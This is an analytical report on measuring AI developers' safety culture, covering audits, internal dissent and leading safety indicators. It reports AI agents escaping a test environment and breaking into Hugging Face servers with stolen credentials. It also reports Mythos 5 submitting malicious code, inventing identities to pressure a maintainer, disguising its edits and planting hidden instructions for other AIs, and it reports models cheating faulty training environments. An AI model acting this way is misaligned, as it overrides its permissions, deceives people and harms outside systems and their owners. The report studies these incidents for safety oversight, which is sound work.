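Changes in rank between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but an earlier edition had 33 indicators, so part of such a change could come from changes to the Index. Changes in a company's commitments are clearer evidence. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

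### What auditors would examine

Neither rating can show how a developer makes decisions when a test result could delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole organization, including parts that outsiders rarely see. Auditors would interview staff and examine governance records, model training, the models the company uses internally, its information security and how it divides computing power among projects.

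The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors depend less on what the company tells them at the higher levels, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two aren't yet feasible. By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so some of the access auditors would need is practical.

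Auditors would assess governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, because these change slowly, and use software to monitor what changes faster. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. If several senior safety researchers left, that should probably trigger one too, since it could quickly change a young company's culture.

Computing power is easy to measure, so a developer that promised a certain share of it to safety research could show whether it kept that promise. But the Baker Panel's warning against treating spending as an indicator of safety applies here too, since a safety team with plenty of computing power may have no influence over releases.

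Audits can also be too narrow, as BP's were. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version SaferAI scored, called for outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under the auditing proposal, auditors would choose their own criteria and judge the substance of the practices.

How auditors are paid is a harder problem. BP paid for the Baker Panel's review, but the panel's members, unlike a firm that audits the same developer every year, had no prospect of being rehired if BP liked the report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and to explore other ways of paying for audits.

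### Can a developer follow every process and still fail?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift toward disaster. Raters and auditors, however, tend to assume that better processes make a company safer.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of the booster rockets, and each flight that returned safely made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually, people who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Affirmative safety would instead require the people who want to go ahead to prove that doing so is safe.

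Barkett and colleagues see the same four causes in AI companies: pressure to release products, confidence from earlier releases that went well, internal divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. On oversight, they compare developers that write and enforce their own safety policies to Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the American aviation regulator. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

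The historical cases support only part of the argument. At NASA and Boeing, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers used the same channels to overrule them. But at Three Mile Island, the paper's third case, the operators' habits had drifted far from the written procedures before the 1979 nuclear accident. The same was true at Texas City, where a supervisor signed off alarm tests that technicians hadn't finished. The Deepwater Horizon fits the argument better, because the crew carried out the pressure test but misread the result. Checking whether people follow a process would therefore catch some dangers and miss others. An auditor also needs to look at the results of the process and whether anyone acted on them.

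All three of the paper's cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often this kind of drift is harmless. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge both this limitation and the lack of a "smoking gun" for AI. When a company weakens its safety framework, it may be drifting, or it may have learned that the old rules were badly designed.

They suggest telling the two apart by checking whether revisions follow new safety evidence, which would point to learning, or competitive events such as a rival's new model, which would point to drift. This is sensible, but dates alone would be weak evidence because competitive events are so frequent. Suppose rivals release one major model a month on average, at random times. The chance that at least one release falls in the month before any given date is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, so most revisions would come within a month after a rival's release even if the two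 were unrelated.

The wording of a revision can reveal more. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. The previous version had no such provision. There is a reasonable case for the change, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer judges itself against the others, they can all use one company's lower standard to justify lowering their own.

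In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. Outsiders can check its reasons against the safety evidence, even if they disagree with them.

AI developers are also much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and many employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organization's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The Texas City case supports their argument, since the refinery's leaders still relied on injury rates after its process safety manager had published a warning about them.

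Under one of the paper's recommendations, a developer would have to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to release the product. This would make warnings harder to lose, and an auditor could count the objections and read the replies.

### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are skeptical of many such fixes. AUC is a common score for a model's performance, and the title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The paper dismisses concern about hypothetical future AI disasters, but its argument about organizations doesn't depend on that view.

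The argument is that engineers can't install a culture and expect it to work, as they can with an operating system. A good culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

Kroll and colleagues are similarly cautious about appointing official critics. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect if the group knows the person is only playing a role. Safety documents can also become a ritual, especially when staff fill them in afterward to satisfy a rule.

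BP's five refineries are evidence for much of this, since they received the same corporate safety programs but had very different cultures. But Texas City's culture seemed to improve after the explosion, so even if managers can't impose a culture, they can probably change it.

A culture that is hard to install may still be measurable, but the difficulty of installing it counts against making a high culture score a condition for releasing a model. Many employees would have jobs or shares that depended on the release, and they would know what they could lose by honestly giving an unfavorable answer. Managers would also have a reason to coach them on their answers.

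The paper describes one measurement that does influence decisions. Engineers who run large internet services often use an error budget, an amount of failure that the company's leaders agree in advance to tolerate. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of downtime. Once the service exceeds this budget, the engineers can delay new features. Leaders can often override the delay, but the engineers' rules are designed to discourage this, and they require a review afterward.

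BP had no such agreement before the Telos survey at Texas City, so the alarming results did not oblige the plant's managers to slow down. HSG254's tolerances are a partial solution, because they determine when senior managers must be told about a problem. An AI developer could go further by deciding, before it surveys its staff, which answers would delay a release.

Downtime quickly costs a company money, which gives error budgets an advantage that safety measures often lack. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

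### What a good or bad score is worth

If nobody measures the organization, outsiders have to judge a developer by its models' test results and the absence of disasters so far. BP's executives made a similar mistake when they judged Texas City's safety by its injury rate. A staff survey would be imperfect, but its errors would probably mostly make the company look better than it is, because frightened employees may give favorable answers and few companies have any reason to make themselves look worse.

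This makes a bad result more informative than a good one. Suppose half of all developers have a serious problem with their safety culture, and that 90% of developers without such a problem get a good survey result, as do 60% of developers with one. A good result would raise the probability that a developer has no serious problem from 50% to only 60%, while a bad result would raise the probability that it has one from 50% to 80%.

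A regulator who adopted the proposal by Wasil and colleagues should therefore give little weight to a developer's high culture score, but treat a low score as a good reason to investigate before trusting the developer's other evidence.

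## OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 and the problem of reading internal dissent

AI developers publish little about their safety culture, so outsiders often judge it by what employees do in public, such as resigning or signing open letters. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny breaking any rules and say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

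### The Hugging Face breach and the Astra article

Two of the three researchers had helped investigate a serious accident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

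OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records of the breach, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and the other was Redwood Research, a safety research organization. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

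On September 1, the technology news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's new Astra model. The model's design reportedly improved performance but made it harder for people to see the reasoning steps they read to check what a model is doing. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. That month, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, partly through disappearing messages.

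### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI said on October 9 that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But it didn't say publicly what any of them had done (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

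The three gave their side in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published on October 8. They denied being the source of the Astra article and added that it had undermined their own work. Each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
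- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning visible, with the knowledge of board members and executives, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

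The accounts of Korbak's dismissal may conflict less than they appear. OpenAI could regard the way he communicated with METR as mishandling information. The disagreement would then be about whether he broke a rule that existed at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the three wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the rules and a list of what each person shared would help resolve this.

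Evidence from the Signal chats may be harder to get. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also as an ordinary precaution when discussing sensitive subjects. Nobody can now use the deleted messages to prove OpenAI right or to clear the three.

The three also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI's rules about collaboration may therefore have been vague, but its rules about secrets could still have been clear.

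The three feared that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good reason to fire them. An employee who doesn't know which rule the three were fired for breaking can't tell whether an ordinary call to METR is safe, and may decide not to make it. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep details of a personnel case private, but the less it explains, the more remaining staff have to guess. Outsiders could therefore learn whether the dismissals discouraged dissent without first finding out whether they were justified.

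### What Congress asked

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. They asked him to promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. They asked what the three people OpenAI had fired had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

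The question about other firings is unlikely to reveal much, because OpenAI already denies firing people for raising concerns and could simply answer no. It would be more useful to know how many people the company has fired for mishandling information, which teams they worked on, and whether anyone who did something similar kept their job. Even then, safety researchers might be overrepresented among those fired because their work brings them into contact with outsiders more often.

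### What departures and open letters can show

The October dismissals resemble an earlier dispute from April 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The similarity is a reason to look more closely, but two episodes in two and a half years are too few to establish a pattern. The three October dismissals also came close together and followed the same round of phone checks, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated cases would be.

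Resignations are more common but even harder to interpret. Suppose a safety team of 100 people loses 15 in an average year. If people leave independently of one another, a year with anywhere from about 8 to 22 departures could easily be due to chance. People also change jobs for ordinary reasons. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni at the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so movement between these organizations is normal.

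A resignation may not be about the employer. According to NPR, the Hugging Face breach contributed to a researcher's departure from Anthropic. In a table of resignations, this would count against Anthropic, although the agents involved in the breach belonged to OpenAI. The reasons people give are more informative than the number who leave, but people who leave quietly may have different reasons from those who publish theirs.

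Open letters are also hard to interpret. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a call to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Many signatures can mean that employees are worried, that they feel free to say so, or both. If nobody at a company signs, its staff might be content or afraid to speak. The July letter was also about the pace of the whole industry, so signers weren't necessarily criticizing their own employer.

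Comparing July's signatures with those on a similar letter circulated after the dismissals would be more revealing. If far fewer OpenAI employees signed the later letter while the number at other companies stayed the same, fear would be a plausible explanation. But OpenAI's staff might also have become less worried, for example because the company had paused work on its most capable models.

### When more reports are good news

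A company's count of internal safety reports depends on two things:

number of reports = number of problems × share of problems that someone reports

A developer with 200 problems would receive 40 reports if its employees reported 20% of them. A developer with 50 problems would also receive 40 if its employees reported 80%. If either count later fell to 20, the developer might have fixed half its problems, or its employees might have become half as likely to report them. Workers at Texas City feared the consequences of reporting, so the leak count there may have been too low.

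The table lists four kinds of evidence that could help to separate these explanations.

| Further evidence | Bad sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are anonymous | More people withhold their names | A new anonymous channel can also raise the share, and people who distrust it may report nothing |
| Time taken to resolve reports | Serious reports stay open for months | Managers can close a report without fixing the problem |
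| The same staff survey, repeated | Fewer people say they would raise a concern | The most frightened people may have left or may not answer |
| What happens to people who report | They lose their jobs or miss promotions more often than similar colleagues | People who already plan to leave may be more willing to report |

A repeated survey would be the most direct test of whether the October dismissals made employees less willing to speak up. If OpenAI surveyed its safety staff about speaking up earlier in 2026, it could ask the same questions again and publish both sets of results. An outside organization should collect the answers, because employees who know that the company checked colleagues' phones may doubt a promise of anonymity.

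For the last row, someone with access to personnel records would have to track, for a year or two, how the company treats people who reported concerns compared with colleagues in similar jobs, because a count of retaliation complaints isn't enough. The EU Code's example on retaliation doesn't clearly cover people who spoke to outside evaluators, but the study should include them. A study at any one company would include few people, so only a large difference in treatment would stand out from chance.

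Trust in the reporting channels isn't enough either. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. A log of internal reports could list these as two concerns raised and two answered, and someone would have to read the answers to learn that the company had put its schedule first.

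### Finding out how much goes unreported

It is most useful to compare the problems employees report with those someone else finds independently. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some fish, release them and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a developer's employees report 40 different problems in a year. Outside assessors, who haven't seen the reports, find 20 problems, 12 of which employees had reported. That suggests employees report about 60% of problems, so the true total is about 40 / 0.6, or 67.

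The next year employees report only 20 problems. If the assessors again find 20 and employees had reported 12 of these, the estimated total has fallen to about 33, and the company has probably become safer. If employees had reported only 6, the estimated total is still 67, so the company has as many problems as before and its employees have stopped reporting many of them.

The method assumes that the assessors are no more likely to find a problem that employees have reported than one they haven't. If both groups mostly notice obvious problems, the estimate of the total will be too low. The numbers are also small, so a drop from 12 reported problems to 6, out of 20 each year, could be due to chance. A developer would need several years of data or a larger sample.

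### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A comparison like this requires outsiders with access to the company's internal workings, such as the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit. On September 12, after the Hugging Face breach, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to stop working with METR or restrict what evaluators could see.

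Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, so it had not ended its work with METR.

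| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six people from METR | Four organizations |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | Each works within an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Four organizations are more likely than one to notice different kinds of problem, and OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss a criticism that several of them shared. But the assessors work within an agreed scope, so one hired to examine a model's reasoning might never hear that managers had ignored a warning about testing. Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding such a warning, because people with an employee's access can follow a problem from one team to another. However, Anthropic's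 other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the public depends heavily on six people from one organization.

Both companies can remove text from the reports. They need some power to do this because a report could reveal a model's design or a weakness hackers could exploit. But a company might call something confidential only because it is embarrassing. Assessors could guard against this by marking every redaction and stating whether the missing text would change their conclusions.

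Delays can do as much damage as redactions. A warning about a model is much less useful if it appears after the model's release. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who wants to keep working there may find it hard to refuse.

Funding can create a similar pressure, as it does for auditors paid by a developer. A nonprofit funded by donations doesn't need the developer's fees, but it may still fear losing access that its donors value. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for public authorities that have the legal power to inspect a bank whether or not it agrees. Readers of an assessor's reports should know who paid for the work, how long the agreement lasts and who can end it.

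These assessors can look for new problems, which was not the task of BP's independent monitor. They may also make it safer for employees to raise concerns, because an employee can show an assessor a document inside the company's own systems, without using a personal phone or deciding alone what an outsider may see. This would work only if the rules clearly allowed it and managers couldn't find out who had talked to the assessors. The Baker Panel took a similar precaution when it interviewed refinery workers without BP's lawyers in the room.

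OpenAI's assessors would be a poor choice to investigate the October dismissals. METR's communications with Korbak are part of the dispute, and the organization declined to comment on the firings. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Someone with experience of workplace investigations and no ties to either side could read the company's evidence in private and publish a finding limited to whether OpenAI's written rules at the time prohibited what each of the three had done.

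## A trial set of indicators for an AI developer

An AI developer could adapt API's four tiers, which run from serious accidents (Tier 1) to the routine work that prevents them (Tier 4). The indicators proposed here are original to this report. No developer or regulator has adopted them, and their numerical limits are guesses that a company would have to revise with experience.

### Numbers that could mislead

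BP's injury rate was accurate, but it didn't measure the risk of an explosion. Some figures AI developers watch could mislead in the same way.

A refusal score is the share of dangerous requests that a model turns down. It may be weak evidence of how the model behaves during a long task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the challenge.

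*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code, this time in a simulation without internet access. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer, who approves changes to the code, was a real person outside the test. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, so a test made up of questions would have given it good marks. But even with all 16 added, it attacked in every run where they let it continue the task. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

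Security scores can be just as narrow. Before the incident, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The score did not measure whether the model would attempt such attacks itself. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in the July test tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the company had at least warned in earlier publications that its models would sometimes take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

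Users complain about what they notice, such as slow answers and unnecessary refusals. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors had no reason to complain about the missing filters, and may even have complained less, because such filters sometimes block harmless questions.

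A developer may have no serious incidents on record because no one has looked for them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It later counted four. The earliest of the first three dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi therefore doubts the company's assurance that its monitoring would reveal a model that had gone badly wrong.

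### What would count in each tier

The oil industry bases its safety indicators on leaks. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is an unauthorized action, something an AI system does to people or computers without the agreement of those people or the computers' owners. Developers also worry about people misusing a model, so the table includes failures of the safeguards against misuse.

| Tier | What would count | Example |
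|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unauthorized action or failed safeguard that leads to a death or serious injury, $1 million or more in damage, or the theft of an advanced model | An agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies |
| 2 | An unauthorized action that reaches outside people or systems, or dangerous help that a safeguard should have blocked, with less serious consequences or none | An agent breaks into another company's server and copies a file |
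| 3 | An unauthorized action that stays inside the developer's systems, or a safeguard that is missing, switched off or faulty | A monitoring program stops working for a week |
| 4 | Whether staff do the safety work they planned | Share of action items closed on time |

Tier 2 includes events that hurt nobody, because once an agent has broken into a stranger's computer, the damage may depend mostly on what happens to be stored there.

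Anthropic's August 2026 account of its own failures gives good examples for Tier 3. The company searched recent evaluations and found several badly configured test environments that models had taken advantage of, though none had led to outside systems being compromised. It had also found serious faults in training environments, the tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. Such a fault is like a thinning pipe that an inspector finds before it bursts. In April the company stopped changes to these environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use, for problems that included rewarding the model for cheating.

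Refineries calculate event rates by dividing the number of events by hours worked. A developer could use the hours its agents run instead, but that total may grow very quickly. If Tier 2 events rise from four to six while agent-hours triple, the rate falls by half. The developer should therefore publish both the number of events and the rate.

### Testing the definitions on the July incident

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, the agent invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept its malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected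 the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This was a Tier 2 event by the definitions in the table. A rule that counted only broken instructions would have missed it, because AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, and so would a rule that counted only escapes from a test environment, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access. The event is easy to classify by asking whether the maintainer had agreed to take part.

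A failed attack could arguably count as Tier 1. A large enough gasoline spill is a Tier 1 event even if it never ignites, and AISI admits that in several cases the attack failed only narrowly, because people were alert. But API can classify a spill by its weight, while there is no agreed way to measure a failed attack. One possibility is to estimate how many computers would have run the malicious code if the maintainer had accepted it.

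The count is also open to dispute, since it could be 19 actions, 10 runs or one evaluation. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The simplest approach would be for each developer to record one event, with the number of runs and actions beside it.

AISI bears much of the responsibility. It switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, which is common in tests of a model's maximum ability. It set up some prompts wrongly, so the challenge seemed impossible to solve within the rules. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behavior began on July 25. Staff noticed it on July 28 because of unusual network traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI accepts that a test environment must prevent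 harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The developer may still be at fault, because the other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic first emphasized the need to discuss how to evaluate agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of August, the company had acknowledged alignment failures as well as security failures.

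Both organizations should therefore record the event, and an industry total should count it once. The developer should list events in outside tests separately from those in its own operations. Otherwise a company could improve its figures by giving its models to fewer testers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model about six weeks after the incident without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The timing doesn't establish that the incident was the reason, but a counting rule shouldn't reward a developer for withholding a model from outside testers.

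### Eight indicators for Tier 4

A developer would calculate most of these every quarter. The trigger is the point at which senior managers must act.

| Indicator | Numerator / denominator | Source of data | Trigger | Likely way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action items closed on time | Items closed by their original due date / items due that quarter | Log of corrections from audits, tests and incident reviews | Below 90%, or an item on a severe risk 30 days late | Closing items without fixing anything |
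| Evaluations finished before release | Evaluations reviewed before the release decision / evaluations in the original plan | Dated test plan and minutes of the decision | Below 100% | Planning fewer evaluations |
| Exceptions to the safety framework | Decisions that departed from it / decisions it covers | Decision log | Any exception goes to the board within a week | Loosening the framework instead |
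| Testing time cut | Planned days not used / planned days | Test plan and computer logs | More than 20% | Planning a short test |
| Unmonitored agents | Agent-hours outside monitoring / all agent-hours | Computing logs compared with monitoring logs | More than 0.5%, or any unmonitored agent with access to sensitive systems | Leaving some uses out of the total |
| Warnings wrongly dismissed | Dismissed warnings that a second reviewer upholds / dismissed warnings rechecked | Random sample of warnings from automated monitors | More than 5% | Rechecking only easy cases |
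| Turnover and vacancies in safety posts | Posts empty or refilled during the quarter / approved safety posts | Personnel records | More than 15% | Abolishing posts or renaming other jobs |
| Willingness to raise concerns | Staff who would report a concern and expect action / staff invited to answer | Anonymous survey by an outside organization, twice a year | Below 60%, or a fall of 10 points | Coaching staff on their answers |

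OpenAI already publishes a version of the fifth indicator. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents was outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. That figure is low, but it covers only coding. Anthropic found that its effort to improve monitoring had missed evaluations, and that it had generally checked only a sample of evaluation records afterward. If a company leaves evaluations out of the total, it can report almost complete coverage without monitoring evaluations, where these incidents happened.

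The sixth indicator also comes from Anthropic's experience. The company's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This indicator is the only one of the eight that measures failures found by checking (Hopkins's type B), and it may be the most informative.

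Original dates and plans expose rescheduled work, but a company can still plan too little. If AISI's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was never in the plan, skipping it wouldn't have lowered the second indicator. An auditor should compare each plan with the one for the previous model and ask about anything missing.

A test can also run for its full planned time and still be too short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use. If the review ran for the full 24 hours, the fourth indicator would have been zero.

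Counting exceptions has a similar weakness, because thezvi expects developers to change a risk threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A company should report both the number of exceptions and every revision that loosens its framework.

The survey score is the percentage of everyone invited who gives favorable answers, so people who are afraid to respond still lower the score. If 200 people receive the survey, 100 respond and 80 of those give favorable answers, the score is 40%, not 80%. Some people don't respond because they are busy, so the change in the score from one survey to the next is more useful than the score itself.

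Outsiders would need to check these figures against the underlying records. The METR staff Anthropic has let in could do this, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Publication may be harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could at least disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. A competitor would learn almost nothing about building models from the share of action items closed on time, so a developer would have little excuse for redacting it.

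### An invented developer over four quarters

Suppose a developer moves a dozen engineers from safety tools to its main product at the start of the second quarter. These are its results for the year.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints per million conversations | 40 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Tier 1 and 2 events | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 3 events | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Action items closed on time | 46 of 50 (92%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
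| Evaluations finished before release | No release | 12 of 12 | No release | 9 of 9 |
| Agent-hours outside monitoring | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Staff willing to raise concerns | No survey | 66% | No survey | 54% |

The transfer that improved the product also left fewer people to fix safety problems, so complaints fell by almost half while the action-item figures got worse. An executive who saw only the first two rows would see fewer complaints and no serious incidents, and would probably conclude that the transfer had done no harm.

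The action items reach their trigger in the second quarter. The drop from 46 to 43 could easily be chance, and a manager might find nothing wrong, but checking is quick because only seven items are late. By the fourth quarter the evidence is much stronger. If the items are independent, a difference as large as that between 46 and 35 out of 50 would occur by chance about 1 time in 100. In practice, one audit may give a single team ten related items, which makes a large difference by chance more likely.

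Over the year, 37 items miss their due dates. Suppose 14 of them are for connecting new agents to the monitoring system. Those delays would explain why the share of unmonitored agent-hours has risen almost tenfold, and managers would know where to look first.

The falling Tier 3 count is not reassuring, because the company has probably become worse at finding failures now that more agents are unmonitored and fewer staff are willing to speak up. The perfect scores for evaluations don't show that the plan for the second release contained three fewer evaluations than the plan for the first. There may be a good reason, such as a smaller update, but the board should hear it before approving the release.

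The board knows from these figures that the company is preparing to release a model while more of its agents run without monitoring and more of its known faults go unrepaired, but it can't tell whether a serious accident is likely. A sensible board would delay the release until the overdue monitoring work was finished, and move some of the engineers back to their previous work.

In spring 2026, Anthropic made a transfer in the opposite direction, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict conditions before going back, and most had done so by early summer. The gap in monitoring evaluations remained, so a developer can do a large amount of safety work on time and still overlook something important.

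### Where the comparison with a refinery fails

API can define a leak by the kilograms of material that leave a pipe, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. A model is meant to send answers to millions of people, and whether an answer is dangerous depends on who receives it and what they already know. The best approach is to start with events that are easier to define, such as unauthorized access to a computer, the theft of a model or a filter that stops running. API also started with rough thresholds and changed them in later editions. Starting with these events would leave out harms that build up slowly across many conversations, such as false beliefs or emotional dependence, which need a different kind of study.

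A second difficulty is that there are few advanced developers and they have had few serious accidents, so nobody can test the indicators on a thousand sites. But developers can run experiments that would be too dangerous at a refinery. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty training environments that had rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, didn't misbehave as much. This is direct evidence that Tier 3 faults can lead to Tier 2 behavior, at least when there are many of them.

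A large developer could also check whether its teams with more overdue action items went on to have more Tier 3 events. That would not show whether the same indicators predict disasters.

AI companies also change faster than refineries. Texas City's tower stood for decades, but a developer may replace its best model within months, so last year's figures may describe a system nobody uses. The rules change too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than three years after version 1.0. In the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models became more capable.

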